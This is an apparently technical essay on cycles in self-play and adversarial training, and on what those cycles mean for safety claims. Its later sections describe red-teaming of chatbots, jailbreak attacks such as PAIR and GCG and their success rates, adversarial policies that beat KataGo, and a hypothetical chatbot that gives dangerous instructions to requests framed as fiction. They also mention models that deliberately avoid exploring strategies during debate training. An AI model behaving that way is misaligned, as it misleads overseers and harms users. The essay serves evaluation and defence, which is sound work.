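Both gradients vanish only at the origin, which repels the learners in continuous time. Farther out, the y⁴ term pulls them back in, so they settle on a loop with a radius of about 1.15. Extragradient with steps of 0.05 also loops, at a radius of about 0.8. With steps of 0.2, its extra damping brings the learners to the origin. On a training curve, the larger step size would appear to solve the problem, but the second learner could still gain 0.025 by moving from y = 0 to y = 1. Because the gradient at the origin is exactly zero, an engineer would have to freeze x, nudge y slightly and train y alone to find that gain.

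## Interventions on opponents and training data

Another way to stop a cycle is to change what the learner trains against. In the strategy game with three openings, the program lost the ability to stop an early attack because its opponents no longer attacked early. Suppose scouting lowers the win rate by 1 percentage point when no attack comes and raises it by 50 points when one does. If a share p of training opponents attack early, scouting raises the average win rate when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 2%. It is therefore enough to keep a few old opponents that attack early in the training mix. If the program stops scouting, it immediately starts losing to them, and training restores the skill.

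How the developer draws from the opponent pool, the store of past or specially trained opponents, also matters. If only one of 100 saved versions attacks early and the program meets them all equally often, attackers make up just 1% of its opponents, so it still does better if it stops scouting.

A pool can't remove genuine trade-offs. Fictitious play responds to the opponent's whole record, yet play still rotates in both rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game.

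### Saving players, moves or a mixture

In 1997 Rosin and Belew introduced the hall of fame, which saves good players from earlier generations as opponents for later ones. They tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, used a modern version for simulated predators and prey. In each generation, each side goes through four steps:

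1. Draw ten opponents at random from the archive of the other side's past champions.
2. Make 40 slightly altered copies of the current player and score each against those opponents.
3. Use the scores to estimate which changes help, and adjust the player accordingly.
4. Add the best copy to the archive.

Neural fictitious self-play, or NFSP, stores moves instead of players. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each player two networks. One learns a best response to the opponents, and the other imitates the player's own past best responses, so it approximates the player's average strategy. Training repeats these steps:

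1. At the start of each game, choose the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise.
2. Save every move and its result in a memory of recent play, which trains the best-response network.
3. If the best-response network played the game, also save its moves in a second memory, which trains the average network.

The second memory is a random sample of everything saved since training began. Once it is full, each new move has a shrinking chance of replacing a random old one, so early and late moves are equally likely to be in the sample. When Heinrich and Silver replaced this sample with a window of the most recent moves, training on a small poker game diverged. A sample weighted towards recent moves gave noisy results. Unmodified NFSP reduced exploitability to 0.06. Since the versions differed in which moves they kept, this is good evidence that the old moves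 mattered. It doesn't show that NFSP is the best choice, and in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, NFSP did no better than well-tuned policy gradient methods.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keep whole strategies and calculate how to mix them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the loop:

1. Start each player's pool with one random strategy.
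2. Play every combination of strategies in the pools and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, such as an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies.
4. Train a new strategy for each player against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures.
5. Add the new strategies to the pools and return to step 2.

Suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pools, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. Scissors was trained only against paper and loses to rock, which could restart the cycle in ordinary self-play. But here rock is still in the pool, so once scissors joins, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response beats that mixture, so the process stops.

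Other mixtures of the opponent's strategies reproduce other methods. Putting all the weight on the latest strategy makes the players repeatedly respond to each other, as Ann and Ben did, while weighting every strategy in the pool equally gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium may do badly against opponents who play strategies outside it, so they give every strategy in the pool a minimum probability.

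One drawback of the method is that the payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. With 20 strategies per player, it has 400 entries for two players and 160,000 for four. Each new strategy may also have to learn basic skills from scratch, and in the worst case the pool must include every strategy in the game, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot and colleagues describe a parallel version that avoids storing the table but only approximates the original method. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that the usual guarantees don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. The method is still used, and *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies it to problem-solving rules written by language models.

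### AlphaStar's league of opponents

Choosing opponents from the learner's past versions with equal probability wastes games on those it nearly always beats. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, favours opponents the learner still struggles to beat. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call this prioritised fictitious self-play. If the learner beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's selection weight is (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>, where a higher p concentrates training on the hardest opponents.

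In the pool with one early attacker among 100 versions, suppose p = 2 and the program beats the attacker 40% of the time and each other version 90% of the time. The attacker's share of games then rises from 1% to 27%, and falls as the program relearns its defence. This defensive skill should level off at a win rate of about 86% against the attacker, where the attacker makes up about 2% of games. Prioritised sampling therefore limits how much the program forgets but may not prevent all forgetting.

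Old versions can't reveal a weakness that none of them exploits, so the league also trains specialists. It has three types of agent:

- **Main agents** play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every type, with priority for the hardest. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and older main agents they can no longer beat.
- **Main exploiters** train only against main agents, to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to a model that imitates human players.
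- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat every player in the league. They follow a similar 70% rule but have only a one-in-four chance of being reset after each save.

In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals gave an example of what AlphaStar learned from the exploiters. It had learned to plug a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit, because an exploiter would probably have slipped through otherwise.

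The researchers compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setup with one map, one match-up and main agents only. They rated each agent against a separate set of test opponents and measured forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
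| Past versions, hardest favoured | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Adding past opponents to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points, which corresponds to winning about 51% of games, but it raised the worst win rate from 46% to 71%. An engineer who looked only at ratings would have missed most of the benefit. Training on past versions alone also limited forgetting, but those agents were much weaker after the same number of steps, so current opponents are still needed for fast learning.

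Adding main exploiters also raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. But these gains required training more agents, so the comparison doesn't show whether exploiters are the best use of extra compute.

AlphaStar's full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each trained on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, so three-quarters of the chips went to exploiters, which served as opposition. Of the almost 900 players saved during training, the least exploitable mixture gave most of its weight to recent ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign of little forgetting or cycling. This is good evidence about the strategies in the league, but it can't rule out a weakness that no league player found. Training also started from human games and penalised departures from human play, which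 may have helped limit cycling.

### An archive may not be the best memory

Nolfi and Pagliuca compared the hall of fame with three other methods, using small wheeled robots in a simulated arena. Predators scored higher for catching prey sooner, and prey for evading capture longer. Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps. The researchers then tested the best predator from each of the 40 runs against the best prey from every run.

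| Method | Source of opponents | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Every past champion, equally likely | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | Up to 25,000 champions, with dominated ones removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | One archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | A current population of 80, with no archive | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods made progress in the long run, but only the Generalist method improved steadily. Players from the other three sometimes got worse against earlier or later opponents. The plain archive is handicapped because it draws half its opponents from the first half of training, when players were weaker.

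The Generalist method checks whether an improvement also helps against opponents that weren't used to produce it. Each side has 80 players. Every 20 generations, the program picks ten players at random and finds the ten opponents that do best against them. It trains copies of the ten players against those opponents, then tests the copies against all 80 opponents. Copies that outperform the worst players in the population replace them. The method is therefore likely to discard a change that helps against the ten training opponents but hurts against the other 70.

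The equal budgets and the tests between independent runs make this stronger evidence than a grid from a single run. But the Generalist method kept 80 players per side while the plain archive developed one, so its advantage may come partly from variety. Archive* also beat the plain archive by adding populations, which supports that explanation. Nolfi had helped develop the Generalist method in earlier work, and all the results come from one task. The experiment had no comparison run without a safeguard, so it doesn't show how much cycling an archive prevents.

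Even the best method left weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey but started spinning harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth.

### When old opponents use up the budget

Every game against an old opponent is one fewer against a current one. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, measured this cost in a four-player card game. Each agent trained on about 320,000 games on a laptop, against copies of its current version, earlier checkpoints, or the strongest scripted player. In tests against three copies of that scripted player, where an equally good player would win 25% of games, the results were:

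- 43.5% after training against the current version
- 40.6% after training against earlier checkpoints
- 37.8% after training only against the scripted player

Patwa suggests that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner can already exploit, so it learns less from playing them. The difference between the first two results is small. Each comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. Training against current opponents also gave better results against the two weaker scripted players and with a second learning algorithm, so the direction of the difference is fairly consistent.

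Patwa didn't test the agents against their own past versions, so these results don't show which agent forgot more. They are compatible with the AlphaStar comparison, where self-play also looked good by rating. As Patwa notes, a longer run might benefit more from variety.

Past versions of one learner may also share its blind spots. Ananda Kumar's *ALPHA-KITTEN* (2026) studied this in Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The opponent pools contained saved versions of the learner and fixed opponents, including a random player, a scripted player and agents trained earlier. Two training recipes differed only in how they drew opponents. One drew them as usual, while the other restricted the draw to fixed opponents at least 40% of the time.

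Ordinary draws also included some fixed opponents, so the actual share of fixed opponents under the 40% rule was about 94% in the first tenth of training and 58% to 60% in the last tenth. This share wasn't recorded for the recipe without the rule, but it ended at around 30% in two other recipes that also lacked the rule.

With the rule, the agents did better against opponents unlike themselves but worse against other agents trained by self-play. Two language models won 7.3% of their games against the agents, compared with 14.8% without the rule, and the agents' win rate against the scripted player rose from 95.4% to 97.3%. In a tournament of 20 trained agents, however, their average place fell from 14.0 to 17.7.

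Results against the language models are the best evidence of wider ability, because the random and scripted players were already in the training pool. Each recipe was run with only one random seed, and the tournament agents from each of these two recipes were checkpoints of a single run. The result therefore doesn't establish that 40% is a good share, or that the same trade-off would appear in another game. Developers of language models also vary the opponents. For example, GPT-Red's attacker trained against several defenders.

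### How often to deploy a retrained predictor

A company can't bring back last year's users as training opponents, but it can control how much its model changes between deployments. Mendler-Dünner and co-authors studied two deployment schedules, which Anagnostides and colleagues summarise. Greedy deployment releases the model after every update. Lazy deployment makes several updates on data from the current deployment before releasing the new model.

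In the hospital example, raising the predicted readmission rate by one point lowers the actual rate by b = 1.1 points, so full retraining makes the swings grow. If each update instead moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the readmission rate in the latest data, and the hospital makes k updates before deploying, each deployment multiplies the error by −1.1 + 2.1 × 0.9<sup>k</sup>.

| Updates per deployment | Error multiplied by | Deployments needed to cut the error to 1% |
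|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 0.79 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 10 | −0.37 | 5 |
| 20 | −0.84 | 28 |
| 50 | −1.09 | never |

Making a moderate number of updates between deployments works best here. Many updates on the same data amount to full retraining, and the swings grow with 29 or more updates per deployment. Deployments are usually the slow part, because the hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes after each one.

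The table assumes that people react fully before the next data arrive. Zrnic and co-authors studied gradual reactions and showed that separating the speed of the model's updates from the speed of the population's response can stabilise learning. If behaviour moves a tenth of the way towards its full reaction each day and the hospital retrains fully each time, the multipliers are the same as in the table, with days between retrainings in place of updates. Daily retraining shrinks the error by 21% each time, while retraining every 50 days makes it grow.

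Frequent retraining therefore helps when people react slowly, and small updates help when they react quickly. DARC used an extreme form of this separation by freezing its questioner before training the solver. Like partial steps, these schedules do not stabilise a self-fulfilling prediction whose feedback strength is above 1.

### Data from past deployments and random traffic

A developer can also train on data from several past deployments, which resembles fictitious play. If the hospital gives every deployment so far equal weight, its predictions become 30%, 9%, 20.55% and 20.17%, quickly approaching the stable 20%. Pooling only the two latest deployments would also be enough here, because it prevents growing swings whenever b is below 2, but stronger reactions require pooling more deployments.

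The old data in a pool become misleading when behaviour changes for other reasons. Pooling can also make self-fulfilling loops settle much more slowly, as in Hardt's example of language models trained partly on their own output. R-Diverse's memory bank instead uses past questions to penalise new ones that resemble them.

Random traffic weakens the feedback loop. For example, a video service could give a small share of users recommendations that don't depend on its predictions. Suppose feedback is self-fulfilling with strength 1.1, so ordinary retraining diverges. If 20% of traffic is random and the model trains on all the data, the average feedback falls to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and the error halves about every five retrainings. Training only on the random traffic would remove this feedback but leave far less data.

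The random group is also a useful control. If its behaviour rises and falls in step with everyone else's, the cause may be a season or another outside change. The control is imperfect because earlier recommendations may already have changed those users' tastes.

Users in the random group get worse recommendations, which may be acceptable for videos. In a hospital, assigning follow-up care at random could deny it to patients who need it. These calculations also assume that everyone reacts in the same simple way, so a company would need to measure the feedback in its own system before choosing a schedule or a share of random traffic.

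### Which intervention suits which diagnosis

Quick tests should come before compute-heavy remedies. For instance, playing the latest version of the learner against its old checkpoints takes far less compute than training a league. If the latest version still beats them all, an opponent pool may only slow the learner down.

| Diagnosis | Suitable intervention | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too large for a stable equilibrium | Smaller steps or extragradient | Slower training, or extra gradients |
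| True cycle in a two-player zero-sum game | Extragradient, a pull towards a reference strategy, or averaging | Noise, bias or stored checkpoints |
| Loops sustained by noise | Larger batches or less random exploration | More compute, or fewer discoveries |
| Latest version loses to opponents it used to beat | Pool that favours hard opponents, mixed with current self-play | Games spent on old opponents |
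| No single strategy does well against all the others | A mixture of saved strategies, as in PSRO | Large payoff tables |
| Strong within its own run but weak against outsiders | Exploiters, several populations or fixed outside opponents | More compute, and possibly weaker play against similar agents |
| Lengthening cycle in a game that isn't zero-sum | Changing the payoffs, such as how a recommender shares out users | Remembering past play may not stop the cycle |
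| Retrained predictions alternate | Partial steps, fewer updates per deployment or pooled data | Slower response to real changes |
| Retrained predictions run away in one direction | Random traffic or a penalty on large predictions | Worse service for some users, or biased predictions |
| Slow convergence | Longer training or a faster update rule | A pool may slow learning further |

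## What cycling means for safety claims about trained behaviour

None of the interventions above is certain to stop a cycle, and a developer may not know that one is under way. Suppose a company trains a chatbot against an attacker, a second model that learns to write prompts that draw out harmful answers. The two models cycle, and for a fifth of each cycle the chatbot gives dangerous instructions to anyone who presents the request as fiction. The company might make any of four claims:

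1. This checkpoint behaves well.
2. Training removed the bad behaviour.
3. Further training will keep it away.
4. The equilibrium of the training game is safe, so the trained chatbot is safe.

The first claim can survive the cycle, within limits. The other three can't.

### What a passing test covers

If the company freezes the chatbot at a good point in the cycle, the test results still apply to that version, but not to its successors. Suppose each update moves the chatbot a tenth of the way round the cycle. If one version passes, the next has a one-in-eight chance of failing, and at least one of the next eight is certain to fail.

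Users can still find new attacks after a chatbot is frozen. A chatbot that passes a fixed list of test prompts is like a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays paper against an opponent who always plays rock. The player wins every game until the opponent switches to scissors, then loses every game. A safety claim about a checkpoint therefore needs to name the attacks that the checkpoint withstood.

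How the company chose the checkpoint also matters. A company that trains until some version passes will eventually find one, even if the chatbot misbehaves for most of the cycle.

### How many checkpoints to test

To make a claim about the whole run, the company has to test several points in the cycle. If each evaluation falls at an independent random point, it has an 80% chance of missing the bad behaviour. The chance that three evaluations all miss it is 0.8³, or about 51%. With thirteen, the chance is still 5.5%, so the company needs fourteen to bring it below 5%.

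| Share of cycle with the behaviour | Chance that three random tests miss it | Random tests needed to bring this below 5% | Evenly spaced tests per cycle that always catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 | 5 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 | 10 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 | 20 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 | 100 |

These figures assume that a test always detects the behaviour when it is present. If a test detects it only half the time, a behaviour present for 20% of the cycle needs 29 random tests instead of 14.

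The last column shows that even spacing is more efficient, but it works only if the company knows the length of the cycle and the behaviour occurs in one unbroken stretch. Otherwise, regular tests can miss the behaviour every time. Suppose each cycle takes 10,000 steps and the chatbot misbehaves from step 5,100 to step 7,100. Tests every 2,500 steps would always fall at steps 0, 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 of the cycle, so they would never detect the misbehaviour. Varying the interval at random avoids this problem.

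### Attack and defence in Go

The fullest evidence on the second claim comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained adversaries to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and it lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

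They trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring. The researchers call this a "cyclic" attack, referring to the shape of the stones rather than a cycle in training. The adversary won 97% of its games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a superhuman setting. Even with 10 million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

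The adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. This non-transitive cycle includes one of the strongest Go players, although the spinning-top picture predicts little cycling at that level of skill.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the ring attack won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 search steps per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 steps per move. The May result therefore did not show that training had removed the weakness.

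Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. The first was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. The second was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table combines the two teams' results.

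| Defence | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, a new type | 512 | 91% |
| Positions from both those attacks added, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
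| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained adversary never played the defenders from the first eight rounds, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the final defender. It still found a version of the ring attack. The vision transformer lost too, so the older type of network wasn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent that plays the same way may never exploit the mistake.

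### A cycle or a supply of new weaknesses?

Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every defender from the nine-round experiment. With at least 16 search steps per move, each defender typically beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. If the defenders had been cycling, later ones should have started losing to early adversaries again. Later adversaries also generally beat earlier defenders, so both sides were making lasting progress within the run.

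The later weaknesses also resembled the earlier ones. Every adversary in the nine rounds attacked a ring of stones, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and defend against all the attacks in much the same way. The defenders learned to handle each variation without learning the general rule. So the claim that "training removed this behaviour" was true only of particular attacks, not of the type of attack as a whole.

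The experiment doesn't rule out cycling in such training. The defender still trained on games from every earlier round, which works like an opponent pool and may have prevented forgetting. Nine rounds might also be too few to reveal a long cycle.

The swings in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) are harder to interpret. The paper describes eight generations of attacks and defences on the software of a simulated self-driving car and a simulated humanoid robot. New attacks defeated earlier defences, countermeasures restored some protection, and some failures persisted throughout. Around the fifth and sixth generations, the attacking side began to target the new defence itself, which looks more like a new idea than a return to an old one. Each robot had only one run, so the order of wins and losses could easily differ in another.

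### Safe at equilibrium

A theorem supports the fourth claim in some systems. In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the system, proves that at equilibrium the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt, as judged by the reward model used in training.

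The proof uses the game's scoring, in which an unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender and a safe one scores at least 0. A defender that refused everything would never score below 0, so at equilibrium the defender must average at least 0. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could lower the defender's score to −1 by sending only that prompt. The attacker would gain by switching, so the players couldn't have been at equilibrium.

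The same reasoning shows how much the guarantee weakens when training stops short of equilibrium. If safe replies score exactly 0 and the pair's exploitability is 0.2, there could be a prompt that draws unsafe replies 20% of the time. More training doesn't fix this if the pair is in a cycle that keeps exploitability high.

The proof also assumes that the reply to each prompt is fixed, but language models usually sample their replies. When replies are sampled, the proof limits only their average score. If safe replies can score as much as +1, a prompt could draw unsafe replies half the time and still average 0, even at an exact equilibrium.

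Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. They stopped training after 200 steps, by which point the defender gave harmless replies to nearly all of the training attacker's prompts. Attacks from outside training still worked. On a model with 7 billion parameters, PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, succeeded 18.5% of the time, down from 30.5% before training, and an attack spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%. Either training hadn't reached equilibrium, or the judge used in training accepted replies that the judges in these tests counted as harmful.

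### What debate needs from training

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that people can't easily check. One model defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a human judges a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a "prover" breaks its argument into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate moves to that claim.

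The main guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator plays a best response to it. At an approximate equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. This requires, among other conditions, that the prover can answer the smaller claims and that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in their probabilities. Neither player may be able to gain more than α, which must be below

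ε / ρ<sup>d+1</sup>,

where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in the smaller claims.

This tolerance can be very small. For a guarantee of 90% accuracy, ε is 0.02. With ρ = 4 and a debate three levels deep, α must be below 0.02/256, or about 0.00008, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only about 0.004 on the same scale. A run that cycles even slightly could exceed the tolerance, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

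Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff. But their theorem shows only that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's payoff low. In a cycle, the current estimator might be temporarily weak, which would make a dishonest prover's payoff look good. The researchers recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the estimator stays close to a best response. This should help if the estimator gets that close, although extra discriminator updates alone didn't make the Dirac-GAN converge.

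*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research agent is safe. The argument's first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. The proposed evidence of convergence is that further training brings diminishing returns and the outputs look reasonable. But a cycle can also produce a flat reward curve, and the outputs may look reasonable when someone checks them.

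The sketch also contains a better test, meant to detect models that deliberately avoid exploring some strategies. The developer freezes the prover and trains the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator had little left to gain. This measures half of exploitability, and freezing the estimator while training the prover would measure the other half. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch, and the open problems they list include whether ordinary training can find the equilibrium.

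### When the guarantee covers only the average

Some training methods come with a guarantee for the time average of play. Ann and Ben's averages had an exploitability of 0, but at every stage one of them was using a move that lost every round. If a developer deploys the last iterate, the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Drawing a saved checkpoint at random for each conversation would deploy the average, but this may not be safe either. The average can be hard to beat in the training game and still be unacceptable to the public. If a fifth of the checkpoints give dangerous instructions in response to the fictional request, then about a fifth of the conversations with that request will produce them. A user who tries in five separate conversations has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting them at least once.

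### Relying on further training

The third claim also appears in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, who rely on continued training to keep the agent's error rate below a set limit after deployment. This works if training corrects the agent whenever its behaviour drifts, but if training cycles, the updates themselves move the agent towards the part of the cycle where it behaves badly.

The sketch limits the danger by assuming a low-stakes setting, where a few mistakes can't cause serious harm. An average guarantee is more useful there, because the developer deploys each version in turn and the overall error rate is the average across versions. But a cycle can bunch the errors together. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day with an average error rate of 1%. If all the errors fall within one-fifth of the cycle, the rate in that period is 5%, or 50 errors a day instead of 10. The developer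 would have to show that the setting can tolerate 50 errors a day during that period.

Stopping the updates avoids this problem, but the company then depends on a frozen model while its users and attackers adapt.

### Uncertainty guarantees under repeated retraining

The same issue arises when developers promise how often a predictor will be right. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A developer measures the model's errors on calibration data it didn't train on, then makes the sets large enough to cover 90% of those cases. The promise holds if new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, but deployment can break that condition by changing how people behave.

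Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) showed in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* how far such promises can hold at a performatively stable point. Their result depends on L, the largest possible change in any event's probability per unit of change in the model. In the hospital example, L equals b, the strength of the patients' and doctors' reaction.

When L is 1 or more, no method with a finite amount of data can guarantee both 90% coverage and informative answers in every environment. The proof uses two environments where predictions are almost self-fulfilling. In one, the true rate is slightly above whatever the model predicts, until it nears 100%, and in the other it is slightly below, until it nears 0%. The difference is too small to detect in the available data, but the stable points are at opposite ends of the scale. When the outcome is yes or no, a method must choose one end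 to give an informative answer, and the correct choice differs between the environments.

This worst-case result about runaway feedback doesn't rule out guarantees for every system with strong feedback. The hospital with b = 1.1 is above the threshold, yet Hardt's calculation gives its stable point from two retrainings if the reaction is linear and sampling error is negligible.

When L is below 1, guarantees are possible, but the amount of data they need grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, that is about 4 times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. A small measurement error δ shifts the estimated stable point by δ/(1 − L), so the developer also has to measure more precisely as L approaches 1.

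The guarantee also weakens if the model hasn't reached the stable point. At a distance of ε, coverage at the stable point can fall short by up to Lε. With b = 0.95, the hospital's prediction is still 8.1 percentage points from the stable 20% after four retrainings, so a 90% guarantee drops to about 82%.

Mahrous and Di Pietro focus on the stable point because they assume that companies retrain their systems until they stabilise. That is the wrong target for a predictor that keeps alternating, because its users never experience the stable point. But part of the proof still shows that if the developer calibrates on fresh data collected after deploying a model, the 90% promise holds for that model, whatever the value of L, as long as people's behaviour then stays the same.

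The old calibration can't safely carry over to the next model. At b = 1, the hospital's actual readmission rate alternates between 10% and 30%, so a guarantee calibrated to hold 90% of the time in one period could hold only 70% of the time in the next. In an experiment with real credit data and simulated gaming by applicants, prediction sets calibrated on historical data fell well below 90% coverage as the gaming increased. Retraining and then recalibrating kept coverage close to 90% but made the sets wider.

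### Reasons for not assuming the worst

Safety depends on the worst behaviour in the cycle, and in many cycles even that is harmless. A chatbot that alternates between a formal and a friendly tone poses no danger if it refuses the same requests in both. Cycling players can even earn more than they would at equilibrium, as in Shapley's game.

Repeated patching can also make a system harder to attack. In Go, the nine-round defender lost 81% of its games to the separately trained adversary at 512 search steps per move but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues found that beating KataGo again took more compute per unit of win rate after its developers had patched it. They think much more training of this kind could plausibly make attacks require too much compute to be practical. An attacker needs only one successful attack, but raising the compute required still protects against attackers who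 have little of it.

There is little direct evidence of safety-relevant cycles in frontier models. The clearest evidence would be a model that loses a safe behaviour, regains it and loses it again over several cycles. The Go results don't show that pattern, and OpenAI's smaller experiments for GPT-Red suggested an arms race in which both sides kept improving. But detecting a cycle requires saved checkpoints and repeated tests, so a developer who has neither can't treat the lack of evidence as reassurance.

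### What a developer should report

A developer who claims that training removed a behaviour should publish a checkpoint matrix, with every saved attacker tested against every saved defender. If an old attack fails for a while and then works again, the matrix will show it. The developer should also give the number of trials in each cell and mark any changes in the training method, because these changes can also create patterns in the matrix.

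Developers should report the failure rate of the worst checkpoint alongside the average and the rate for the deployed version. In the research agent example, the failure rate averaged 1% but was 5% in the worst period. Readers also need to know how many checkpoints the developer tested and how far apart they were, since three tests can easily miss a behaviour that is present for a fifth of the cycle.

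Independent opponents are necessary because a matrix from one run covers only the attacks that the run produced. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares a model trained with Self-RedTeam to one trained with the paper's own method, AdvGame. PAIR, an automated attack, succeeded 45% of the time against the original model, 37% against the Self-RedTeam model and 7% against the AdvGame model. GCG, another automated attack, succeeded 23% of the time against the Self-RedTeam model and 25% against the AdvGame model. AdvGame therefore looks far better than Self-RedTeam when tested only with PAIR, but about the same when tested only with GCG. Developers should use several attacks, including at least one trained from scratch against the frozen final model, and state how much compute each attacker had.

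Finally, the developer should repeat the tests after every update, including those for failures that earlier training appeared to fix. For predictors, this means collecting new calibration data once people have had time to react. If running every test after each small update is impractical, the developer can rerun the tests for old failures each time and train a new attacker before each major release.
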